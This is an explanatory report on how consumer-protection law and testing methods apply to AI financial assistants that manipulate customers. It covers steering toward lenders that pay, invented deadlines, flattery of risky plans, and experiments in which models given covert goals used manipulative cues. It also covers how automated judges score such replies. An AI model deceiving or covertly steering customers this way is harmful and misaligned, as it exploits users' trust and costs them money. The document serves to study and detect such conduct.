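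The circular did not cover advertising that is clearly separate from the recommendations. The CFPB was less concerned about an operator that takes payments but ignores them when it ranks products. It saw a greater risk in excluding providers that do not pay if very few then remain on the list.

### When it is reasonable to rely on a chatbot

Under the 2023 statement, reliance on a company can become reasonable if the company tells people that it will act in their interests, or if it takes on the role of acting for them or helping them choose between providers. The circular added that a company can imply that it will act in people's interests, for example by stressing its expertise or offering to find the "right" product. Personal questions and a link with a trusted institution, such as a university, can also make reliance more reasonable.

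An assistant in a loan comparison app easily meets this standard, because its purpose is to help people choose and it asks about their circumstances before it recommends anything. Whether a lender's own assistant meets it depends more on how the assistant talks. Most people know that a bank wants to sell its own loans, but an assistant that says "I'll help you work out the best way to clear this debt" invites a different kind of trust from one that says "here are our loans".

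General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The reliance ground applies only to a covered person, and it is unsettled whether a model developer is one. The developer must also gain something from the customer's trust. If no seller pays for or influences the answers, as Anthropic says of Claude's finance feature, bad advice may be careless but it is not abusive on this ground. By contrast, a customer talking to one of OpenAI's Sponsored Agents has clicked an ad and so has less reason to expect loyalty. That could change if the sponsor's agent appears in the same window as the ordinary assistant and talks the same way.

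A disclaimer helps the deployer only if it addresses the reason people trust the assistant. "AI can make mistakes" warns about accuracy, so a customer who reads it may expect errors but will still assume that they do not consistently favour a particular lender. "This is not financial advice" and OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary describe a legal status, and few customers could explain its consequences.

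"We recommend only lenders that pay us, and we put the highest payer first" is much better, because it tells customers not to rely on the app to act in their interests. But customers would still have to notice and understand it. The CFPB treated evidence that users don't realise money influences a tool's recommendations as support for reasonable reliance. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, many people failed to identify the sponsored products even when they were labelled. A deployer would therefore need to test whether its customers understand the disclosure, and to check that the assistant doesn't contradict it by saying "I've looked at everything, and this is the best one for you".

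### How LOAN compares under the three tests

The table covers the versions of LOAN from the analysis of deception and unfairness, plus one in which the customer loses nothing. The deployer is a loan comparison app in every row except the last.

| Version of LOAN | Deceptive or unfair? | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|
| App says 29% is the best rate available | Deceptive, and probably unfair | Probably, since the app profits from the trust it misuses |
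| App promises to find the right loan and omits the one at 14% | Probably both | Probably, and reliance is the clearest ground |
| App lists both loans with their rates, puts the partner's first and hides the payment | Possibly deceptive about the order; probably not unfair | Arguably, because payment determined the order |
| Partner's loan also costs 14%, and the app recommends it because of a hidden payment | Possibly deceptive about the reason; not unfair | Arguably, but an enforcer would have little reason to bring the case |
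| A lender's own assistant offers its 29% loan and ignores rivals | Probably neither | Probably not, unless it presents itself as the customer's adviser |

The results differ most in the third and fourth rows. In the third, a claim of unfairness normally fails because customers could see the cheaper loan, but a claim of abusiveness depends on whether the app exploited its customers' trust. Many people choose the first item on an adviser's list because they assume it is the best, and the app earns money from that assumption.

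The fourth row involves process harm but no outcome harm. An abusiveness claim is still possible because the test does not require substantial injury. However, the app's advantage must be unreasonable, which is hard to argue when the customer gets an equally good loan.

The CFPB suggested judging the advantage by asking whether the company would have received the same benefit without the customer's misplaced trust. Suppose the partner in the unfairness example pays the app 300 for each of the 4,000 steered customers, and the cheaper lender would have paid 200. Honest recommendations would have earned the app 800,000, and steering earned it 1.2 million. The extra 400,000 is a rough measure of what the app gained by exploiting the customers' trust. The CFPB did not require this calculation, but it would make a case much easier to explain to a judge.

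### Human advisers with hidden loyalties

The CFPB has already brought reliance cases against companies whose staff steered people. The closest to LOAN is its 2021 case against SettleIT, which negotiated with lenders on behalf of people in debt. According to the complaint, the company told customers that it would "work in their interests only" but prioritized settling debts owed to lenders affiliated with it. SettleIT settled the case. A hidden payment to a comparison app creates much the same conflict of interest as SettleIT's hidden affiliation.

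ITT Educational Services, a for-profit college chain, fought its case. In 2014 the CFPB alleged that ITT had given new students short-term credit that many could not repay, and that its financial aid staff then pushed them into expensive private loans. The students had reason to think the staff were there to help them, although ITT benefited from the loans. In 2015 a federal judge in Indiana allowed the abusiveness claims to proceed, including the one based on reliance. ITT closed the following year, before any trial. The ruling shows that a court can let a reliance claim proceed even when the people giving the advice plainly work for the seller.

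A third case shows how two grounds can overlap. Access Funding bought people's rights to future compensation payments for lump sums that the CFPB alleged were typically only about 30% of the payments' value. It sent customers to a lawyer, Charles Smith, for advice on the deal. The complaint alleged that the customers did not understand that Smith's advice was not independent. The CFPB cited this in 2023 as an example of exploiting a lack of understanding. The same theory would apply to an assistant whose users never consciously decide to trust it and do not know that anyone is paying for the answer.

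### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

The CFPB's reading of the test has changed with each administration. In its first policy statement, in January 2020, the CFPB said it would generally call conduct abusive only if the harm to consumers outweighed the benefits, would avoid bringing an abusiveness claim on the same facts as an unfairness or deception claim, and would usually not seek penalties from companies that had tried in good faith to comply. The first limit brought back the weighing that the unfairness test already required. The CFPB rescinded the statement in March 2021 and replaced it two years later with the broader one.

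In May 2025, Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, withdrew 67 guidance documents spanning more than 14 years. They included the 2023 policy statement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The CFPB withdrew the circular on steering at the same time. In his notice, Vought said that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents during a review, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The chatbot report provides no official interpretation of the abusiveness test.

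The CFPB has not adopted a new interpretation. In 2025 it said it was considering a rule or other steps, such as a request for information, on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Covington expected any rule to focus on defining abusiveness (*Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits*, 2026). In July 2026 the CFPB released a delayed agenda that scheduled the first preparatory step for November, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). The CFPB would then normally have to propose a rule and consider comments, so a binding definition is unlikely to come soon.

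Withdrawing guidance does not change the statute. The circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements on companies, and the ban it interpreted is still in force. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Agenda Shows Where Existing Rules May Change* (2026) warned companies not to mistake a smaller federal agenda for a general reduction in risk. An enforcer can still make the circular's argument in court. A judge would have to decide whether it is right, but that would be true even if the circular were still in place, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The main practical loss is that deployers can no longer point to a current federal document that says where steering begins.

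### The CFPB's capacity in late 2026

A federal case against the deployer in LOAN is unlikely at present. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the CFPB's recent work in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026). It found that the CFPB had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases because they did not fit its new priorities. The CFPB had started one enforcement case since adopting those priorities, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year.

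The CFPB also lost 679 employees, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026. It has proposed cutting its workforce by 67%. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that a federal judge put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director.

President Trump has nominated Brian Johnson as director of the CFPB. Johnson is a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. The Senate Banking Committee approved the nomination by 13 votes to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Democrats objected that he was too close to the industry. The full Senate had apparently not voted by early December, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026) was then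 urging senators to support him. Mark Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, has been acting director since August, according to Berry's *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (2026).

The CFPB will also no longer publish consumers' own accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, so outsiders can see less of what goes wrong. A single customer rarely knows that an assistant has steered them, but a journalist or state investigator could spot a pattern in a hundred complaints about the same lender.

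### State enforcement

Dodd-Frank also lets state attorneys general and state regulators enforce its ban on abusive practices. The CFPB published an interpretation of these powers in 2022 and rescinded it in May 2025, as NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries* records, but the powers come from the statute. An attorney general cannot sue a national bank for breaking the Act's general ban, but that limit would not protect the comparison app in LOAN.

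The CFPB now intends to pay less attention to companies that states have "ample" authority to supervise. GAO found that the CFPB had not defined "ample" or identified the companies, and that it had withdrawn from joint examinations and enforcement with the states. State officials may therefore have to bring more cases with less federal help. A case about an AI assistant could be expensive, because investigators have to obtain and interpret the deployer's instructions, training targets and transcripts.

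California and New York also have their own bans on abusive conduct. Since 2021, California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation has been able to act against abusive practices by many consumer finance providers, under a state law that ties the meaning of "abusive" to Dodd-Frank.

New York's FAIR Business Practices Act took effect on 17 February 2026. The state's general consumer law had banned only deceptive practices, and the Act extended the ban to unfair and abusive ones. Its definition of "abusive" closely follows the federal grounds, including reasonable reliance. Only the attorney general can enforce the new bans, so customers cannot sue under them. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation.

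The New York law is especially important for general-purpose assistants because it applies to businesses in general, so the state's attorney general would not have to settle whether a model developer is a covered person. If such an assistant secretly favoured a lender that paid its developer, the attorney general could argue directly that users reasonably trusted the assistant and that the developer exploited that trust.

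### Is "abusive" too vague?

Banks have long complained that they cannot tell what conduct the word "abusive" forbids. In its response to the 2023 statement, BPI (2023), a trade group for large banks, objected that the CFPB had defined "unreasonable" by quoting dictionaries. One definition, "exceeding the bounds of reason or moderation", gives a compliance officer little guidance on how to rank loans. BPI also argued that Congress must have meant "abusive" to cover something more egregious than unfair or deceptive conduct, since it would otherwise have had no reason to add the word.

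The second argument is weaker. None of the four grounds mentions egregious conduct, and "abusive" can add to the law by covering different conduct. Bair had recommended the word to Congress as "a more flexible standard", which suggests a wider ban. But that flexibility supports BPI's complaint about uncertainty.

Courts have been fairly unsympathetic to the complaint. The judge in the ITT case rejected the argument that the ban was unconstitutionally vague, and other federal judges refused to dismiss abusiveness claims in 2017, 2018 and 2020. The grounds are also more specific than the word "abusive". An enforcer relying on the last ground has to show that the customer trusted the company, why that trust was sensible, and how the company took advantage of it. A deployer can check its own assistant for the same three things before launch.

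The objection is much stronger in cases like the third row of the table, where both loans are visible and payment affects only their order. Comparison services need income, and they can't tell from the word "unreasonable" how far a commission may influence a ranking. The circular had clarified part of this with its examples of paid placement and its treatment of separate ads. Companies had asked for clarity, but the CFPB made the test vaguer by withdrawing the circular without replacing it.

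A new federal rule could restore some certainty, but it could also narrow the test, for instance by requiring egregious conduct or substantial injury. A substantial injury requirement would remove most of the difference between abusive and unfair practices. California might have to follow the narrower reading because its law refers to the federal law. New York wrote the grounds into its own statute, so its courts could keep the broader meaning. If they did, a company that runs one assistant nationwide would still have to meet the broader test in New York.

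## Turning the legal tests into a working definition

A tester cannot apply every legal test to each of the thousands of replies an assistant gives. A single working definition of manipulation would make the job manageable, and a court could use it too. None of the tests discussed so far provides one, because most of them address other problems, such as unsuitable advice or false claims.

The table shows what an enforcer has to prove under each test. "One route" means the element is one of several ways to break the rule. "No" means an enforcer can win without proving the element, though evidence of it would usually help. The last three rows are EU law.

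| Test | False belief | Bad fit | Conflict of interest | Exploited weakness | Reliance | Intent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitability** | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| **US conflict rules** | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **UK Consumer Duty** | One route | One route | No | One route | No | No | One route, if foreseeable |
| **UK 2024 Act** | One route | No | One route, if hidden | One route | No | Rarely | No |
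| **US deception** | Yes, actual or likely | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **US unfairness** | No | No | No | No | No | No | Substantial, actual or likely |
| **US abusiveness** | One route | No | No | One route | One route | No | No |
| **AI Act, article 5(1)(a)** | One route | No | No | One route | No | No | Significant, actual or likely |
| **AI Act, article 5(1)(b)** | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Significant, actual or likely |
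| **Directive 2023/2673** | One route | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Intent is the only point on which the tests nearly match. They differ most on loss, which a claim of unfairness requires but a claim of deception does not. A definition copied from any one test would miss conduct that another covers.

### Manipulation in EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm threshold, but an enforcer need not show that the person's ability to make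 an informed decision was impaired. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation. An assistant might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who scored its replies gave those techniques good ratings.

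Under the guidelines, incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate steps to prevent harm. Invented facts may also fall outside it if the provider warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts. The Commission gives health, education and elections as examples of such contexts. The deployer in INVESTMENT would point out that finance is not listed, and a regulator would reply that the list is not exhaustive.

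In its guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is honest about its aims and gives people accurate information they can evaluate. A system that reads customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is using persuasion, while one that does so secretly, to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to pay, is using manipulation. An assistant that noticed the INVESTMENT customer's fear and used it to time a sales pitch would closely resemble the second system.

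The harm threshold excludes much more than the line between persuasion and manipulation does. Relevant factors include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A likely cost of 11,250 to a 62-year-old with 60,000 in savings is a strong candidate for meeting the threshold. The 1,670 in LOAN is borderline, though heavy debt can count as a "specific" economic situation under article 5(1)(b). The version of LOAN with a partner's rate of 15% almost certainly falls below the threshold, because the effect on each individual must be significant and each customer loses only about 105. Under the US unfairness test, an enforcer could add those losses together.

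However, the AI Act is easier to use than the UK's 2024 Act for personalised influence. Under the AI Act, authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they can examine the effect on a specific person when a system tailors its manipulation.

The guidelines are non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpreting the law. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because the fines are so high. Article 5 changed in 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary of the amendment, reports two new bans that apply from 2 December. They cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so neither affects financial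 advice.

### Financial services sold at a distance

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for example online. It is narrower than the AI Act but has no threshold of significant harm. Under the directive, traders may not design or run their online interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" consumers or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions (Council of the EU, 2023). The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, cover practices that have this result "either on purpose or in effect".

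National governments must also act against at least one of three specific practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking for a choice the consumer has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. These descriptions fit buttons and pop-ups better than conversations. A recommendation always gives one choice more prominence, so a ban on the first practice, read literally, would cover good advice as well as bad.

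The rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Distance Marketing Reforms* (2026). Ireland did the minimum on dark patterns. Its regulations require traders to explain the main factors they use to rank offers and how much weight each one has. That rule would still be useful for the app in LOAN, which would have to disclose that a lender's payment affects the ranking. Ireland also made breaches of its online interface rules a criminal offence.

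The directive gives consumers a right to human help when a trader uses online tools, and its recitals mention chatbots and robo-advice. Before signing, a customer can ask for a person, free of charge and during business hours. After signing, the right applies only in justified cases. In INVESTMENT, a conversation with a human adviser might well have exposed the false deadline. But if another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, those rules apply instead, which could remove the right for many loans and investments. The customer in INVESTMENT could not rely on the directive's 14-day right to withdraw, which excludes fund units and other products whose prices move with the market.

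### Sunstein, Calo and Willis

In the best-known general definition, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to think a choice through (*Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, 2015). Warning a driver about a crash or reminding someone that a bill is due is not manipulative, but subliminal advertising clearly is. A vivid presentation about the advantages of a particular mortgage is a borderline case.

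The definition depends heavily on "sufficiently", which Sunstein deliberately leaves open. Like "inappropriately" in the Consumer Duty guidance, the word gives a compliance officer little help. Sunstein offers a more practical sign of manipulation, which is that people who discover what happened often feel betrayed, with good reason. The customer in INVESTMENT would feel this on learning that the offer never ended, but a customer whose adviser gave an honest but gloomy forecast would not.

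Sunstein also distinguishes the objection that manipulation denies people a fair chance to decide for themselves from the objection that it can leave them worse off. The second is weaker when the manipulator is well informed and wants to help, as when the person being manipulated is a smoker desperate to quit. Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, proposes two changes to Sunstein's definition to bring it closer to judging actions by their effect on people's welfare. The disagreement matters for finance because it determines whether a false deadline for an excellent fund counts as manipulation.

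*Digital Market Manipulation* (Ryan Calo, 2014) is about the scale and precision with which companies can exploit customers' biases. Shops have long exploited biases that most people share, such as the tendency to see 9.99 as much less than 10. Calo argued that a company dealing with customers through software can also collect enough data to learn each person's own biases and when they are strongest, then adjust its offer to match. He proposed, among other remedies, that companies have review boards like those that oversee research on human subjects.

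In *Deception by Design* (2020), Lauren Willis considered what happens when software also designs the sales material. A company sets a goal, such as more sign-ups, and uses machine learning to try many versions and keep the ones that work. If confused customers sign up more often, the software will drift towards confusing designs without anyone at the company choosing them. Training an assistant on completed sales is a fairly similar process, which is a strong reason not to base the definition on intent.

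### Must anyone intend it?

Sunstein's definition refers to an "effort" to influence people, which suggests a purpose. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines dark patterns in language models to include strategies "whether intentional or emergent". The definition leaves the developer's intent open because outsiders often cannot tell whether somebody designed a behaviour or the model picked it up in training.

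If the definition doesn't require intent, an honest mistake can look like manipulation, but the direction of the mistakes helps to separate the two. Suppose an assistant gets an offer's closing date wrong in 50 conversations. If these are simple errors, some dates should be too early and others too late. If 45 of the 50 are too early, chance is a very poor explanation. Errors equally likely to go either way would produce 45 or more early dates only about twice in a billion tries.

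The deployer may not have planned the deadlines, because the model could have learned to write them from advertisements for offers that end tonight. The assistant would still be using a manipulative technique that it learned from training data, which is the situation the Commission describes. The definition therefore doesn't require intent, but a tester should look for a pattern before calling an error manipulation.

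### Must the customer lose?

The AI Act requires significant harm, actual or likely. This threshold makes some sense for a ban with fines of up to 7% of turnover, but much less for testing. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately counted smaller harms in their experiments. It would be unethical to cause serious losses to study them, and small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society. A company that tests its assistant before launch also has no losses to count yet, so it can only assess the assistant's behaviour.

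A definition of manipulation should not require a loss. In INVESTMENT, share prices might rise 40% over the next two years, leaving the customer well ahead despite the fear, the false deadline and the charge. The assistant would have behaved in the same way if prices had fallen. Courts do not usually excuse a careless adviser just because the market rose.

A tester can judge whether the advice went against the customer's interests at the time the assistant gave it. The advice to put the 20,000 into shares did, whatever happened afterwards. Going against the customer's interests is a good reason to treat a case as serious, but it isn't part of what makes an influence manipulative.

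### Is personalisation enough?

The suitability rules require a financial recommendation to fit the customer, so personalised influence cannot be suspect in itself in finance, though Calo's work might suggest that it is. The Commission likewise accepts that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. It is also unclear how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite one team that found messages tailored to people's psychology significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

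Whether an assistant's use of a personal fact is manipulative depends on what it uses the fact for. A good adviser uses the customer's need for 20,000 to choose a product, but using the customer's fear to choose a sales pitch is manipulation, even if both facts came from the same message. A deployer could check this by asking whether it would be comfortable telling the customer how the fact was used. It could easily say "We suggested a savings account because you need the money soon", but not "We mentioned poverty because you seemed anxious".

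### A definition and a checklist

Under the resulting definition, an AI financial assistant manipulates a customer when it influences a financial decision by exploiting a weakness or the customer's trust in a way that bypasses or weakens their reasoning. The manipulation is harmful if it also steers the customer away from their own interests, judged by what the assistant knew or should have asked at the time.

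A tester can apply it with three questions:

1. What technique did the assistant use, and would it still have worked if the customer had understood it? The evidence is in the transcript. False deadlines and hidden payments both qualify, and the eight manipulative cues that researchers have used in experiments are a good starting list.
2. What weakness or trust did the technique use? The evidence is what the customer said, what data the assistant held and how it presented itself.
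3. Did the advice depart from the customer's interests? The evidence is the customer's stated aims and a comparison with the other options.

The first two questions decide whether there was manipulation, and the third decides how serious it was. Shi and colleagues give the third question more weight. They define a dark pattern in a language model by whether it steers people away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests. This definition produces fewer false alarms, but it would not cover an assistant that lies to sell a good product.

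### Five cases

| Case | Technique? | Weakness or trust? | Against the customer's interests? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning about debt | No | None used | No | Not manipulation |
| Prompt to save more | Usually no | Inertia | Depends on the customer's debts | Usually not manipulation |
| Flattery of a bad plan | Yes | Wish for approval | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| False urgency for a good product | Yes | Fear of missing out | No | Manipulation |
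| Undisclosed sponsor | Yes, if the payment affected the advice | Trust in a neutral adviser | Depends on the product | Manipulation, and harmful if the product is worse |

**The debt warning.** Suppose the customer in LOAN pays 24% annual interest on the 6,000 and repays 150 a month. An assistant could truthfully warn that clearing the debt will take almost seven years and cost about 6,200 in interest. That is frightening, but only because of the arithmetic, which the customer can check. If the assistant repeats the warning every time the customer asks about other lenders, the warning is still true, but the assistant is now using it to stop the customer from comparing loans.

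An assistant might suggest moving 200 into savings every payday and make this the default. Defaults work partly because people don't get round to changing them. If the customer can see the default and cancel it in one step, it doesn't interfere with their reasoning, and Sunstein considers most nudges of this kind not manipulative. A prompt that isn't manipulative can still be bad advice. For someone who pays 24% on card debt, each 1,000 put into an account earning 4% costs about 200 a year compared with paying off the cards.

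**Flattery.** A customer plans to put all 60,000 into one company's shares, and the assistant calls the plan bold and well researched. This can happen without a sponsor, and the deployer may gain nothing except a happier user. Conflict rules would not cover this, and the abusiveness test would be hard to meet because the deployer has taken little or no advantage of the customer. Suitability rules would apply if the praise amounted to a recommendation to buy.

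Customers may not notice it either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of replies in eleven scenarios, one reply neutral and the other containing a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed commercial agendas and invasions of privacy, but often missed flattery and politeness or treated them as normal. A few preferred manipulative replies that they found comforting. The study was small and used prepared examples, but it is a good reason not to rely on complaints to detect flattery.

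The laws disagree most about false urgency. In one version of INVESTMENT, the assistant uses a false deadline to sell a plan that is probably suitable, with 20,000 in savings and 40,000 in the index fund. The sale causes no substantial injury, so the unfairness test doesn't apply, and no significant harm, so the AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't either. But the deadline is a material false claim under US deception law, and the UK's 2024 Act bans it in all circumstances. The checklist follows US deception law and the UK Act, even though the plan is probably suitable, because an assistant that has learned to invent deadlines won't use them only to sell good products.

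**The hidden sponsor.** If the assistant recommends a loan at 29% because the lender secretly pays the app, the answer to all three questions is yes. If the lender's loan is as cheap as any other, the third answer becomes no, but the advice still counts as manipulation under the checklist, as it might under the reliance ground of the US abusiveness test. The case is harder if the app takes the payment but ignores it when choosing loans. A tester could check this by removing the payment from the assistant's instructions and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If it never does, the payment has not steered anyone, though failing to disclose it may still break a disclosure rule.

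### Where the checklist goes wrong

The second question rules out very few cases. Everyone is afraid of something, and most people trust an assistant at least a bit, so a tester who has found a technique will nearly always find a weakness to go with it. Testers can still use the question to decide what to vary in a test, but a "yes" is not strong independent evidence.

The checklist can also count influence as manipulation when most people would welcome it. A bank might stop a customer from sending their savings to a fraudster by showing an alarming message and imposing a false "processing delay". This deceives the customer and uses fear, so the checklist counts it as manipulation, though not as harmful manipulation. Sunstein would probably call it justified manipulation, as when police trick a kidnapper. The bank could avoid the problem by asking customers in advance whether they want such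 protection, or by being honest about the delay. A regulator that punished everything the checklist counts as manipulation would discourage banks from trying to stop such fraud.

Omissions cause the opposite error. When the assistant in INVESTMENT says nothing about the index fund, a tester may have no sentence to mark. Sunstein helps a little, because he recognises that fixing people's attention on one true aspect of a choice can be manipulative. But every reply leaves something out. The checklist will therefore miss some deliberate omissions unless the tester also knows what the assistant could have mentioned. In Li's experiment, the missing fact was one the assistant had never asked about.

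The third question can mislead a tester when a customer has unusual aims. Someone might knowingly choose a fund with a higher charge because it avoids companies they object to, and a tester who compared only costs would record the choice as against their interests. The tester should normally go by the customer's own stated reasons. Those reasons are weaker evidence if the assistant supplied them, for instance by praising the fund's principles just after the customer asked about its charges.

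## Testing and monitoring an assistant for manipulation

A tester can apply the checklist to one conversation by reading it, but a deployer also has to know how its assistant behaves across thousands of conversations, most of which nobody will read. The deployer can stage conversations before launch, measure their effect on volunteers, and then monitor real customers. These tests measure different things, so an assistant can pass one and fail the next.

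### Choosing the legal element

"Manipulation" is too broad to test all at once, so it is easier to take one element of a legal test and find a fact that either should or should not change the assistant's behaviour.

| Legal element | Fact to change | What to measure | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Which lender pays the deployer | How often the recommendation changes | No change |
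| Bad fit | When the customer needs the money | Amount kept out of shares | Rises when the need is close |
| Exploited weakness | Whether the customer mentions a fear | Pressure in the messages | No change |
| False belief | Whether the offer really has a closing date | False statements about dates | None |
| Loss | Whether a cheaper product is available | Extra cost of the recommended product | None without a good reason |

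An assistant that ignores who pays the deployer may still invent deadlines, so a pass in one row is weak evidence about the others. Choosing which element to test doesn't show how the assistant behaves, but a deployer that records its measure and pass mark before testing cannot later pick whichever result looks best.

### Writing customer profiles

The tester then invents customers. Each profile needs the legally relevant facts, such as savings, debts and when the customer needs the money, and a description of how the customer behaves in conversation. For their simulated conversations, Akbulut and colleagues wrote four personas that combined high or low knowledge of the subject with high or low resistance to advice. A tester working on INVESTMENT could write eight profiles by varying whether the customer needs 20,000 soon, sounds anxious, and has heard of index funds.

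Another language model can play these customers cheaply, but it may exaggerate how often the assistant manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues found that, in debates about public policy, a model with a covert goal used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies to real people and 22.3% of its replies to simulated people. They attribute the difference to how the two groups behave in conversation. Simulated customers are therefore useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, but a poor guide to how often real customers will encounter manipulation. The profiles also cover only the kinds of customer that their writers thought of.

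### Running matched conversations

In a matched test, the tester runs the same conversation twice and changes one fact. For LOAN, the tester changes only the payment to the deployer and keeps the customer, the loans and the wording the same. Researchers used this method in the experiments with sponsored flights and books.

Suppose the assistant recommends the 29% loan in 124 of 200 conversations (62%) when that lender pays, and in 36 of 200 (18%) when nobody pays. Allowing for chance, the payment raised the recommendation rate by between 35 and 53 percentage points. That is strong evidence that the payment changed the advice, and the tester can get it without knowing why the model behaved as it did.

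Test conversations are hard to keep matched because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. A fixed script solves this but can sound unnatural. A simulated customer sounds more natural but may change the subject, so it is sensible to use both.

Running a test question once is not enough, because an assistant's answers can vary. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. For 27 to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the three answers differed on whether any product was the best. The researchers also sent the questions through the APIs, which software developers use to connect to the models. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of the sources they displayed for the same question, and Gemini's shared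 14.8%. The researchers could not confirm that ChatGPT's website and API used the same model, and the questions were about physical products. Even so, a deployer that tests only the model misses the search tool and hidden instructions in the product its customers use.

The method can miss a preference that the model learned in training. If the deployer rewarded the model during training for selling the partner's loans, the model may still favor them after the tester deletes the payment from its instructions. The tester would then need to compare the model with the version from before that training.

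### Scoring the messages

The simplest scoring rules depend only on which product the assistant recommends. *The Point of No Return* (2026) simulated an adviser that earned commission on what it recommended, and counted its advice as deceptive only if it chose the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. That product is worse for the investor in every respect, so nobody has to interpret the adviser's words. A similar rule works for LOAN, where the two loans differ only in price. Neither rule would catch an assistant that used a false deadline to sell a good product.

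To score the words themselves, a tester needs a list of techniques. Akbulut and colleagues used eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false urgency or scarcity
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- disparaging or scapegoating another group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the media

Their definition of an appeal to fear requires the model to exaggerate a danger or invent one, so an honest warning would not count.

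People cannot read every message, so researchers usually use a second language model as a judge. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was 94.8% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human reviewers only 57.3% of the time on a set of mostly difficult cases. Errors by the reviewers, who were not experts, may explain some of this disagreement. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, they agreed slightly with the judge (0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce) and not at all with the lay reviewers.

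*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a similar problem in classifying how models respond when users disagree with them. On the finest distinction, the automated judge agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. A deployer should check whether its reviewers agree with each other before blaming the software.

Scoring can establish that a transcript contains a false deadline, but not that the customer believed it.

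### Measuring the effect on people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment on this question that includes a financial decision. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, finance or health. The 3,309 people in the finance task thought they were trying out an AI investment platform. Each had an imaginary £1,000 or $1,000 (or a larger sum in rupees) to divide between two funds, aiming to make the most profit over five years. In the UK and US version, the steadier fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more.

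After making a first choice, participants entered one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one fund and to use manipulative cues.
- **Covert goal only:** the same model had instructions to promote one fund, but also not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- **Information cards:** they read six cards, three in favour of one fund and three against the other.

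Participants then chose again. The researchers then asked whether they wanted to discuss the plan with a professional adviser. They also offered each participant a bonus (£1 in the UK and $1 in the US) to keep or stake on their plan. Participants decided whether to stake it believing that a replay of past markets would double, preserve or halve the stake. They learned at the end that there was no replay.

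| Outcome in the finance task | Explicit steering | Covert goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much more money into the fund they already preferred | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Switched to preferring the other fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Staked bonus money on their plan | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Asked to speak to an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |

The first row covers people who already preferred the promoted fund or had no preference, and the second covers people who preferred the other fund. The model clearly outperformed the cards in the first three rows, but the differences in the last row could be due to chance.

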